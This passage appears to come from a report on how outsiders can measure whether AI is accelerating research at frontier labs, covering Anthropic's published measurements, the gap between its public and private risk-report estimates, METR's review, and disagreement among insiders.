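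No measure is reliable on its own. For instance, spending on computing power should grow relative to salaries if AI were replacing researchers, but it would also grow if a company decided to train a larger model. Automation would be a better explanation if headcount also stayed flat and researchers spent less time writing code and more time checking results. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive figures to auditors or governments in confidence, or that governments could publish industry-wide totals.

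Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. The 26% comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped an agreed check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

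For now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues call these releases patchy and warn that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

### What access to the data explains

Inside information changed some researchers' minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw Anthropic's records. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood analysis, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both Greenblatt and METR's team already had technical knowledge, and the new evidence was about what was happening at one company, not how a language model works.

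Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an unusually clear example of a gap between public and private information. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true factor might plausibly have been higher than two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

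People who see the same records still disagree. METR's team was not unanimous and found that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder with full access, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Cotra concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already reached the doubled pace that is a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

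Google DeepMind's staff also have inside data, and their company reported a steady trend. The two companies may be progressing differently, or their indexes and starting periods may not be comparable. An evaluator could find out which by applying the same index to both companies' unreleased models over the same months.

Access to data could therefore explain a good part of the disagreement about whether AI has already made research faster. Some interviewees cited such first-hand experience as a reason for insiders' optimism, and METR's change of mind suggests that they were partly right. Access to data could explain much less of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion, because no company has yet recorded how fast progress is once AI does all the research.
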